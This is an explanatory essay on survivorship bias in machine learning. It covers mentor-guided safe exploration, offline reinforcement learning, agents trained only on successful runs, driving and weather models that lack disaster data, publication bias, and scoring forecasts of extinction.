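An agent might avoid catastrophe but achieve nothing else. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with traps and no resets. They measure the agent's regret by starting it and the mentor in the same state and comparing the total reward each then earns. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is nearly as large as it could be.

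The algorithm meets this harder test without changes. Its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every danger that satisfies local generalisation, so we can count "leaving the path the mentor would have taken" as a catastrophe. If the total chance of leaving that path over 10,000 steps is 1%, the agent loses at most about 100 of a possible 10,000 units of reward on average. Both the average regret and the rate at which the agent asks for help go to zero, and Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier result of this kind for environments with infinitely many states.

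They go to zero very slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the limit on the rate of asking shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out the constants, which could be large, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Rate of asking over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the rate down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

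These are upper limits, and a real agent might need less help. But a camera image contains far more than ten numbers, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is an unsolved problem.

### What the mentor supplies

A mentor has knowledge, from other people's deaths or from reasoning about the danger, that the agent could not safely collect. The agent can benefit from this knowledge by copying the mentor's choice, even without learning the reason for it.

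Copying a mentor can work better than asking the mentor to veto dangerous plans. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if someone proposed it. An agent that explores only through the mentor's own actions is therefore less likely to carry out such a sequence than one that proposes plans and waits for objections.

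The guarantees measure the agent against its mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor's choices are dangerous. Suppose the mentor is a lucky survivor of route B who recommends it to everyone. An agent that copies this mentor perfectly has zero regret but only an 11% chance of surviving ten journeys. Plaut and colleagues argue that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that lacks one.

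Cohen and colleagues compare mentors to parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of traps. A child may break an arm while exploring, but must not break its neck. By the time the parents step back, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. The models of Plaut and colleagues do not include learning from harm the agent survives. They give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their agent cannot do this because it learns only from its mentor.

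### Records in which fatal runs stop early

An agent can also learn without acting, from records of what others did. This is called offline reinforcement learning. An action missing from the records may be harmless or fatal, so many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about whatever the data do not cover.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism can make an agent behave well even when its rewards are wrong. In their simplest example, an agent moves around a grid that contains a key and lava. Touching the key should earn 1 point and touching lava should lose 1. Every recorded run that touched lava stopped at once, while the others continued to the end of the episode or stayed at the key.

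They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or reversed rewards that gave points for lava. The pessimistic agent learned to reach the key every time. An agent that imitated the recorded actions failed because some of those actions led towards the lava.

To see why the agent avoids lava even when touching it earns a point, suppose episodes last ten steps and a recorded run touches lava at the third. The records contain nothing about the remaining seven steps. If the agent assumes the worst possible reward of −1 for each of them, the run is worth 1 − 7 = −6. A run that wanders safely for all ten steps is worth 0. Li and colleagues call this preference for situations where the recorded runs continue a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm maximises the reward it is given while rarely entering situations the data don't cover.

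Good behaviour then depends on the records containing mostly good ways to continue. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to find out when this holds. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, and the recorded runs stop when it falls. When trained with wrong rewards, some pessimistic algorithms often outperformed the policy that produced the data and kept the robot upright for longer.

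The effect largely disappeared for another simulated robot, whose recorded runs all last 1,000 steps however badly they go. Agents trained on those runs with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. The effect was also weaker when the records came from many different policies, because an agent could then stay within the data in many ways, only some of them good. More varied data can therefore make an agent worse if its rewards are unreliable.

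In another test, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that had incurred a safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. These performed about as well as the best specialised safety algorithms, which had used all the data, although safety costs stayed high in one group of tasks.

Deleting the harmful cases from the data would mislead an analyst trying to estimate the danger, but it can help an agent that avoids whatever is missing from the data. The agent will also avoid safe things that nobody recorded.

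The survival instinct also fails if fatal runs are missing entirely from the records. If the records of route B contain only completed journeys, a pessimistic agent has no reason to avoid the route. If they also include the beginnings of the fatal journeys, the agent finds that one journey in five breaks off with no recorded outcome. Li and colleagues exclude the first case from their proofs by assuming that the recorded outcomes of each action follow its true probabilities.

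### Transcripts of success

Developers often train language-model agents, such as those that use websites or type commands into a computer, to imitate transcripts of earlier runs. They usually keep only the successful runs. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reports that the standard procedures discard 60% to 75% of the runs collected.

If an agent makes a mistake in 600 of 1,000 runs and recovers in a third of those, 600 runs succeed, 400 without a mistake and 200 with a recovery. Across all the runs, 60% contain a mistake, and most of those fail. Among the successful runs, only a third contain a mistake, and the agent recovered every time. A model trained to imitate the successful runs therefore learns from examples with fewer mistakes than it will probably make itself, and from none in which a mistake made the task fail.

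In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing failed runs from the training data. They built 5,723 tasks for agents that work by typing commands and recorded a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempting each one. Automatic tests checked whether each attempt succeeded. They then trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on different selections of these runs and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 tasks.

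| Runs used for training | Number of runs | Tasks solved, 8B model | Tasks solved, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Smaller dataset | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successful runs only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All, with training against the failed runs | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

Removing the failures lowered both models' scores by 5.6 percentage points. Part of this drop came from having less data, since both models also scored lower when trained on a smaller dataset that still included failures. They scored another 2.3 points lower when trained on a dataset of the same size containing only successful runs. That is a difference of only two tasks out of 89, so it is weak evidence, although it appeared in both models.

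Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more attempts to correct errors. If so, training only on the successes also gives a model easier problems to learn from. They say that training against the failures gave poor results because it discourages the many correct steps in a failed run along with the mistakes.

### Finding a use for failed runs

A run can also fail at the task it was given and succeed at another. In Ding's example, an agent completes a correct comparison of seven suppliers but then picks one whose price turns out to be just above the user's limit.

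Ding's method looks for what a failed run did achieve and writes a new request that the run would have satisfied. A second language model then checks whether the run satisfies the new request. From 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the method produced 2,144 new training examples. Human raters judged 97% of a sample of accepted examples to be valid.

One model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 17.8% of new WebArena tasks when trained on successes alone, and on 26.5% when the relabelled failures were added. Across four models and two sets of tasks, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Some of the gain probably came from having more examples, because there were only 500 successful WebArena runs. But more examples alone were not enough, since training on the failed runs with their original requests gave a success rate of 13.9%, lower than training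 on the successes alone.

This seems to conflict with the results from Terminal-World, where failed runs helped without relabelling. One possible reason is that the failures came from different kinds of models. Ding deliberately collected failures from a weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whereas Cheng and colleagues used a strong one and gave it guidance on each task. Most of a strong model's failed attempt may still be worth imitating.

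Relabelling gives the agent more successes to imitate, but it teaches little about what went wrong. The method also discards runs with serious reasoning errors, so the model still never trains on some of the worst mistakes.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, used failures as warnings. They trained a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. They first ran an agent three times on each training task and kept both the successes and the failures. Another language model then compared a successful and a failed run of the same task, found the step where the failed run went wrong, and described the risk. The world model learned from these descriptions and then from further practice alongside the agent.

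When the agent proposes an action, the world model either lets the action proceed or describes the failure it predicts, so the agent can reconsider. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 54.6% to 78.9% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and from 72.7% to 80.4% on a smaller version of WebArena. The agent itself received no further training.

In an earlier test, a world model that described only the immediate result of each action raised the ScienceWorld score by just 4 points, which suggests that warnings of failure matter more than predictions in general. Wang and colleagues sampled advice from their early world models and found a warning of failure in 77% of the advice that changed the agent's action, compared with 29% of the advice that left the action unchanged.

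The world model partly fills the role of a mentor here, but it learned from failures that the agent had survived. Wang and colleagues could rerun each task after a failure and compare the results. If a mistake had destroyed the agent and its records, they would have had no failed run to compare with the successful one.

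## Driving and weather models trained on data without disasters

Driving data contain very few crashes, mostly because drivers prevent them. Crashes rarely destroy their own records. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that collisions are rare, that nobody can safely cause large numbers of them on public roads, and that the people who collect the data usually brake or steer away in time. Dangerous moments in driving logs therefore almost always end safely.

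Suppose 1,000 driving situations look equally dangerous and 50 of them end in a crash. A log that keeps only the situations that ended safely has 950 of them, and a model trained on it will estimate the chance of a crash as zero instead of 5%. The log also lacks any action its drivers never took. If they always brake for pedestrians, it has no example of what happens when a car doesn't brake.

This is a problem for driving world models, which take a camera image and a planned path for the car and generate video of what the camera would film over the next few seconds. Engineers hope to use these videos to compare paths before the car takes one. If the model never generates a crash, a dangerous path will look as good as a safe one.

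### Half a second before impact

The Wisconsin researchers tested two existing world models. *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was trained on 1,740 hours of driving video, and *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) on more than 3,200 hours, along with footage of human activities and drone flights. The researchers compared both with their own "neutral" world model, trained on ordinary driving and dashcam videos of real accidents. Crashes made up 41% of its training examples.

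The test used 100 other videos from the same accident collection, all ending with the camera car in a collision. Each prediction started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact. The models received one image and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. Vista and GEM seldom generated a collision, even when the prediction started half a second before impact.

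| Share of generated videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds before a real crash (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Safe clips from the accident collection (50) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Safe clips from an ordinary driving log (100) | 1% at most | 1% at most | 1% at most |

In one scene, a van crosses the camera car's path and the two collide. In Vista's video the van vanishes, and in GEM's the camera car stops, although the path it was given continues. In another scene, the camera car runs into the car ahead. In Vista's video the two cars move at the same speed, so the gap never closes, and in GEM's the lead car accelerates away. In nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes, Vista and GEM avoided the crash either by taking the camera car off its given path or by stopping the gap from closing. The second group includes videos that froze or fell apart, which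 are failures to generate video rather than safe endings.

The safe clips from the accident collection test whether the neutral model had learned to add a crash to anything that looked like dashcam footage. It evidently had not, though 8% is only four of 50 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

When real collisions are rare, even a low false collision rate can make most of the collisions a model generates false alarms. If one moment in 1,000 precedes a crash, and the neutral model generates collisions in 86% of those moments and 8% of the others, about 99 in every 100 collisions it generates will be false alarms. With a false collision rate of 1%, the figure would still be about 92.

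### Choosing between two paths

The researchers then used the generated videos to choose between paths. A program finds the road users in each video, estimates how close they come to the car, and scores the path. It cuts the score sharply if anything comes within half a metre, and rewards suitable progress and a smooth ride.

They first tried this on 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. They picked scenes where two driving programs had each proposed a path and NAVSIM scored one path above 0.9 out of 1 and the other below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959, so choosing at random would average between 0.48 and 0.58. Choosing with Vista's videos averaged 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model's averaged 0.783. These scores imply that Vista led to the better path in roughly 60% of the scenes and the neutral model in roughly 80%.

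In the second test, a person drove a van at up to about 14 km/h while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a cart, in some trials from behind a parked vehicle. In each of the six trials, the researchers took five images from before the dummy began to cross and five from when the van was slowing down for it. They then used the models' videos to choose between driving on and braking, and counted a choice as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

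Before the crossing, Vista was right every time and the neutral model was right 90% of the time. The neutral model's three errors were all to select braking at the last moment before the dummy moved. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model selected braking in all 30 cases and Vista in nine. Images from the same crossing resemble one another, so the 30 cases are closer to six independent observations than to 30. Neither model controlled the van, and the neutral model was too slow to do so because it needs about 23 seconds to generate a four-second video.

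### How much of the gap comes from the data

The researchers attribute the gap between the models to survivorship bias. Training the same model with and without the crash videos would test this, but neither the study nor its supplement includes that comparison. The only thing they remove is an extra training objective that gives more weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. They measure its effect on how closely those road users follow prescribed paths, not on how often the model predicts a crash. The full training took about eight days on eight processors, so a second run would have been feasible.

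Without it, other differences between the models could explain part of the gap. One difference is that the neutral model had trained on videos from the same collection as the test. The starting model is not a difference, because all three start from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model.

The model had also trained to work from a single image. Gao and colleagues write that a model needs three consecutive frames to work out position, speed and acceleration, but the test supplied only one. A single image doesn't show whether the car ahead is moving, so a video in which that car keeps pace is a reasonable guess. The missing frames can't explain GEM's results, because GEM is designed to start from one image.

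The given path may also have been a clue. The neutral model receives it as four future positions. When a prediction starts half a second before impact, the spacing of the frames implies that all four positions come from after the impact. A car moves differently just after a collision, and only the neutral model had trained on thousands of post-collision paths. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would have weakened this clue.

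The neutral model also generates video differently. At each step, it exaggerates the difference between its own prediction and the original video model's, by a factor that rises from 1 to 9 over the clip. If training on accidents made it predict more crashes, this would amplify the effect.

The labelling is less of a worry. People judged by eye whether each video contained a collision, but they saw the videos in random order and did not know which model had made each one. The researchers do not report whether different people agreed on the labels.

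Vista also did badly in the pedestrian trials, which used footage from neither collection, so the neutral model's familiarity with the accident videos probably isn't the whole explanation. Missing crashes are probably an important cause of the gap, but we can't tell from the study how much of it they explain.

The accident videos are also a filtered sample, because people compile them from dangerous moments that ended in crashes. Of the 1,000 dangerous moments above, a driving log contains the 950 that ended safely and an accident collection contains the other 50. A model trained on equal numbers of each would put the chance of a crash at 50%, ten times the true rate of 5%. The safe clips in the test would not reveal this error, because those from the accident collection show the road before anything has gone wrong. A better test would use near misses, where a crash looks likely half a second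 beforehand but does not happen.

### Removing the strongest storms

Unlike the driving study, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on different versions of the world's weather records from 1979 to 2015.

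They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. For one version of the data, they removed every snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed a quarter at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

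| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

The models trained without strong tropical cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker ones to predict how far a storm can intensify. When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm throughout, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable.

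These models predicted the storms' tracks and the world's everyday weather about as well as the others did, so a developer who checked only the usual measures of average accuracy would have missed the problem.

Removing the strong storms from only one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, harmed the forecasts much less. Models trained on strong cyclones only from other oceans predicted three of the 13 western Pacific storms about as well as models trained on the complete data. Storms from higher latitudes with equally low pressure did not help, although plenty of them remained in the data without strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues think this is because heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, whereas contrasts between warm and cold air drive the higher-latitude storms.

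The experiment isolates the effect of the training data much better than the driving study does, although it covers only one model and one kind of weather. It also removed more than driving logs leave out, because the logs still include the beginnings of dangerous situations, while these weather models never trained on a strong tropical cyclone at any stage.

### Rain borrowed from elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 millimetres of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

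In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) traced this success to training data on similar storms in other places. They continued GraphCast's training on altered data, in which no storm of this type outside Dubai produced more than 30 millimetres of rain. The new version still predicted the winds and pressure over Dubai correctly, but its rainfall forecast dropped to just over 30 millimetres. Besides hiding the heavy rain, the alteration trained the model to predict little rain from such storms. Even so, changing data from other places could not have lowered the forecast this much unless the model was using those data to predict rain in Dubai.

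Having an extreme in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast either. Sun and colleagues also examined five storms of the same type that each brought at least 90 millimetres. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres, even though its training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to such models' tendency to smooth out small, intense features.

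### Testing only on disasters

A test that includes only events that turned out to be extreme can have its own selection problem. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. A model that predicts the average will forecast 40°C, which is the best single answer. If we then check only the days that reached 42°C, this forecast will look two degrees too low every time.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, raise this objection to earlier reports that AI models underestimate record-breaking weather. They tested four newer AI systems that produce a range of possible outcomes instead of one, and scored all the forecasts for 2022, including false alarms. The AI systems almost always beat a leading physics-based system on record heat and cold, but their advantage on wind shrank for the most extreme records and in longer-range forecasts.

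This doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet. Each record here is for one place and month, so the models may have trained on hotter days elsewhere, as GraphCast had trained on heavier rain. Selection cannot explain the FourCastNet result, because Sun and colleagues compared several versions of the model on the same 20 storms.

The objection does apply to the driving test, because all 100 scenes ended in a crash. Two seconds before impact, many crashes are still avoidable, so a perfectly calibrated model would often generate a video without a crash. The researchers made one video per scene, so a model that correctly gave every scene a 60% chance of a crash would have scored about 60%. A score of 9% half a second before impact is much harder to explain this way.

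Newer weather models have become better at forecasting real cyclones, though they have improved more on a storm's position than on its intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best of them, FGN, predicted positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models. Extra data on rare events may therefore help considerably, though we can't tell from a database of past storms how a model will handle one stronger than any in it.

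### Generated disasters

Developers who lack records of disasters can try to generate artificial ones. The driverless-car company Waymo (2026) has built a world model that produces scenes its cars have never recorded in nearly 200 million miles of autonomous driving, including a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture and a lion. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo thus draws on events that other people filmed, much as GraphCast drew on rain that fell in other places. The company has published examples but no measurements of whether the events unfold as they would in reality, and a convincing video can still show the wrong outcome, as Vista's did when the van vanished.

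Engineers can specify a crash themselves instead of relying on a model to predict it. The Wisconsin researchers used a separate program to plot collision courses for vehicles and pedestrians in 158 recorded scenes, and the neutral model generated video in which the vehicles and pedestrians closely followed those courses. Such videos can show a driving system what a crash looks like, but they contain no evidence about how likely that crash was.

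Weather researchers can create synthetic storms by altering real ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the recorded conditions that would make a weather model predict that Fiona would hit the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm followed a track similar to Sandy's and had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest synthetic training data as one use for such storms.

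It is less clear whether a model can generate disasters worse than those it trained on. In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown this for physically realistic weather extremes, and they thought physics-based models were a more promising source of artificial storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with rain in southeast Texas. The researchers trained a model without the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and gave it the first hours of each. For a typical excluded storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak intensity.

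This result is better than FourCastNet's, but the task was easier in one respect. Tsao and colleagues told their model to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. A model that can generate extreme storms on request may still fail to forecast them.

They also warn that generated storms should count as scenarios, not as extra years of record. If engineers add 100 artificial floods to ten years of rainfall data, the share of floods in the combined data reflects their choice of 100. The same is true of the 41% share of crashes in the neutral model's training data. Estimating how often such disasters happen still requires real-world counts, such as the crashes that police record and the miles that people drive.

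## What language models can learn from records that others survived to write

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Its training data include many accounts of death, such as accident investigations, histories of plagues and descriptions of shipwrecks by sailors who got ashore. The model can therefore learn about any death that somebody else survived to write about, while the traveller on route B learns from her own experience, which can never include her death.

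Testimony still leaves out some deaths, because a model can read about a death only if somebody noticed it, wrote it down and kept or published the account. A ship that a port lists as missing is a censored case. If a fishing boat sinks and nobody knew it had gone to sea, the case is truncated, and no text about it exists.

People also choose what to write about. Suppose again that 1,000 people take route B and 200 die. Half of those 200 die alone, so nobody hears about them, and the other half die with someone who gets home.

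| | Safe journeys | Deaths | Deaths as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| In writing, if survivors report every journey and every death they saw | 800 | 100 | 11% |
| In writing, if they report every death they saw but only one safe journey in 20 | 40 | 100 | 71% |

Text can make a danger look smaller than it is or much larger. News often makes it look larger. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that news favours events that happened and rarely mentions dull ones that, as expected, did not. But journalists also write less about a company once it has closed. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that data limited to surviving companies under-represent features associated with crises, and that this bias can carry over into a model's preferences.

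Unlike the innkeeper, a language model may have read the rescue service's statistics as well as the climbers' memoirs. It could use the statistics to correct the impression the memoirs give, though having read both doesn't guarantee that it will.

### A literature of successes

Scientists also filter the record when they decide what to publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects estimates of how strong this filter is. One study it cites found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results (findings of no effect) from a set of experiments funded by the American government. Another found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the result.

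If the success rate in the registered reports is the true rate for such studies, we can work out how strong the filter is. The odds of a positive result are 0.44/0.56, or about 0.8, in the registered reports and 0.96/0.04, or 24, in the ordinary papers. A positive result would then be about 30 times as likely to reach print as a negative one. The true figure is probably lower, because researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of, and some researchers rework a negative result until it looks positive.

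Suppose 1,000 laboratories test a treatment that does nothing. About 50 of them will get a positive result by chance, by the usual standard of statistical significance. If all 50 publish, along with one in 30 of the other 950, the literature will contain 50 studies in favour of the treatment and about 32 against. Someone who counted papers would conclude that the treatment usually works.

A language model that predicted these papers perfectly would still be badly wrong about how often experiments succeed. Lee suspects that real models overestimate the chance that an experiment will succeed. To test this, Lee proposes giving models the details available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed, but has not run the test. Models may estimate these chances more accurately than the literature alone would suggest, because they were also trained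 on what scientists write about publication bias.

### Adding failed reactions

Chemists have tested more directly whether failures help a model, but they first had to find some. *Modelling Chemical Reasoning to Predict Reactions* (2016) notes that chemists have little incentive to publish reactions that don't work, so it tested its model on invented failures. It generated them by applying 94 hand-written rules to 36,000 known reactions, which gave plausible products that the reactions don't produce. To learn from failed attempts to make a porous material called HKUST-1, Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, had to reconstruct them because such failures usually go unreported. According to *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent review, chemists still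 don't publish them. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* repeats a warning that models trained only on successes may propose unrealistic ways to make a substance.

In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues published a materials-discovery model trained on failed experiments as well as successful ones. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) report in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* that it predicted which reactions would succeed better than human intuition did. They set out to measure what failed reactions add for a language model that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients. Their model had already trained on about 396,000 reactions from American patents, which mostly describe reactions that worked.

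The main test used reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring-shaped molecule. A product counted as a success if the atom was in the right place and as a failure if it wasn't. Some versions of the model trained further on successes alone. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a separate program learned to tell successes from failures and rewarded the model for products that looked like successes.

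| Training data available | Correct, using successes only | Correct, using failures too |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes and 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes and 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

The model already scored 54.9% before this training, so training on the 22 successes alone produced no measurable improvement. Also using the 748 failures added 3.6 percentage points. But 198 more successes, without any failures, added 13.6 points, and at that stage the method that used failures did worse. This makes sense because a success shows where the atom goes, while a failure rules out only one place.

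Toniato and colleagues also made these failures artificially, by moving the atom to a wrong place, rather than recording them in a laboratory. This method requires knowing the right place. They kept all 748 failures when they removed 198 of the successes, so a model could in principle have inferred some of the missing answers by elimination. Real records of failure would seldom be that complete.

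A second test used real results from automated experiments that try many reaction conditions. With few successes available, using failures raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the reactions that Toniato and colleagues had also used to choose their settings. On a separate test set, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.1%. Here the method remained slightly more accurate even when successes were plentiful. Real failures therefore seem to help a little.

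### Whether failure is now worth publishing

Lee argues that scientists reasonably left their failures unpublished, because finding out whether someone had already tried an idea was often harder than trying it. Experienced researchers knew what fails and passed it on in conversation, so that knowledge never reached the text that models train on. A language model can search an enormous number of reports quickly, so the reason for not publishing failures no longer holds. Lee adds that published failures would give models a less flattering picture of science and might make them better at spotting flawed papers when reviewing.

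The point about searching is the most convincing, because it only requires a model to find a relevant report and describe it. The case for training on failures is based partly on work by Toniato and colleagues, who found modest gains. Lee also cites a method that improved a model using failures alone, on tasks where successes are extremely rare. Lee acknowledges that the article is an argument and contains no experiments.

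Reports of failure also vary in value. A report that a reaction failed may mean that the reaction is impossible, or that somebody used a wet solvent. Lee would label sound experiments that found nothing separately from botched ones, and warns that publishing many unsorted failures could be worse than leaving failures unpublished, as happens now.

Even a large collection of published failures would not show how often experiments fail, because researchers would still choose which ones to report. A register that lists every study before it begins is better. Like the gatekeeper's ledger, it turns truncated cases into censored ones, so readers can at least count the studies that never reported a result. Developers who train agents only on successful transcripts could easily keep such a count, because they discard the failed runs themselves.

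### Scoring a forecast of extinction

No register will ever list a forecast of human extinction as correct. This is a problem for the Brier score, the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the truth, as it was for the mortal learners, and lower is better. Suppose the true chance of extinction by some date is 10%.

| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it does not | Average over both |
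|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Tournaments use the Brier score to encourage honesty because, averaged over both outcomes, an honest forecast of any event scores better than a dishonest one. But people can compare scores for forecasts of human extinction only if humanity survives, and then 0% always beats 10%, even if the true chance of extinction was 90%. Other measures of accuracy have the same defect, because they too can be applied only if humanity survives.

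This problem is separate from the anthropic shadow, because the score rewards an estimate of zero even if survivors judge their past risks correctly.

A catastrophe that only sometimes ends the tournament distorts the scores less than one that always does. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and in half of those cases nobody is left to keep score. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 900 have no catastrophe and 50 have one that somebody survives to score. The forecast with the best expected score is 50/950, or about 5.3%.

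Short contests favour forecasters who ignore rare disasters, even when everyone would survive them. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who always says 0% will beat one who says 1% in about 90% of ten-year contests. Paleka and colleagues describe a related weakness in tests of language models. A model that stakes all its political forecasts on one election result is more likely to come top than a calibrated model. Longer contests and more varied questions reduce these problems, but not for extinction.

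### Learning from questions that already have answers

Forecasts can take years to resolve, so researchers usually test language models on the recent past. They choose questions about the period after a model's training data ends and look up the answers. Some now also train models on such questions, rewarding accurate probabilities.

Testing a forecaster only on questions that already have answers can give the answers away. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and can grade the reply at once. The answer must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. They found that a forecaster could work out the answer this way for at least 3.8% of one set of test questions and 10% of another. If the traveller instead asks whether humanity will die out before 2035, the answer must be no, because the traveller survived.

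Researchers also generate questions from news articles, so the questions depend on what journalists chose to report. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. In that question set, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Other reasonable questions never appear. In 2024, someone could have asked what a certain company would earn in the third quarter of 2025. If the company shut down early in 2025, the answer is zero, but there probably won't be an article to generate the question from. A model trained on such a set gets little practice at predicting that something will cease to exist.

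If the training questions include any about human extinction, the answer will always be no, and the reward will favour a forecast of 0%, though less strongly as the forecast falls. Going from 10% to 1% improves the Brier score by 0.0099, but going from 1% to 0% improves it by only 0.0001. For comparison, a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 on any question. Training might therefore leave a 1% forecast almost unchanged, but no outcome could raise it. Training might also lower forecasts for large wars or pandemics, though this is a guess from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

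Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. Extinction questions can never qualify. Leaving them out of training removes the false reward, but the model then gets no feedback on them.

### Substitutes for the missing outcome

People survive smaller disasters and can count them. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster killing at least 10 million people happens once in 50 years. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes disasters three times rarer, one large enough to kill 10 billion, more people than are alive, would happen once in 1,350 years. If each increase makes them ten times rarer, it would happen once in 50,000 years. There have been too few great wars and plagues to measure precisely how quickly disasters become rarer as deaths increase, and the worst disasters may have different causes. Similarly,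 the weather models trained only on weaker cyclones could not predict how far a strong one would intensify.

Causal reasoning can fill the gap when people can test the parts of an argument separately. Astronomers can check their calculations of orbits on asteroids that miss the Earth, but such tests are harder for a new technology or a nuclear war. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes "conditional trees", in which a forecaster splits a distant event into a series of earlier ones, each of which makes the next more or less likely. The first events should come within a few years, and their outcomes should change forecasts of the later ones. How well AI does on a test of software engineering might meet both conditions, while the winner of baseball's World Series would meet only the first.

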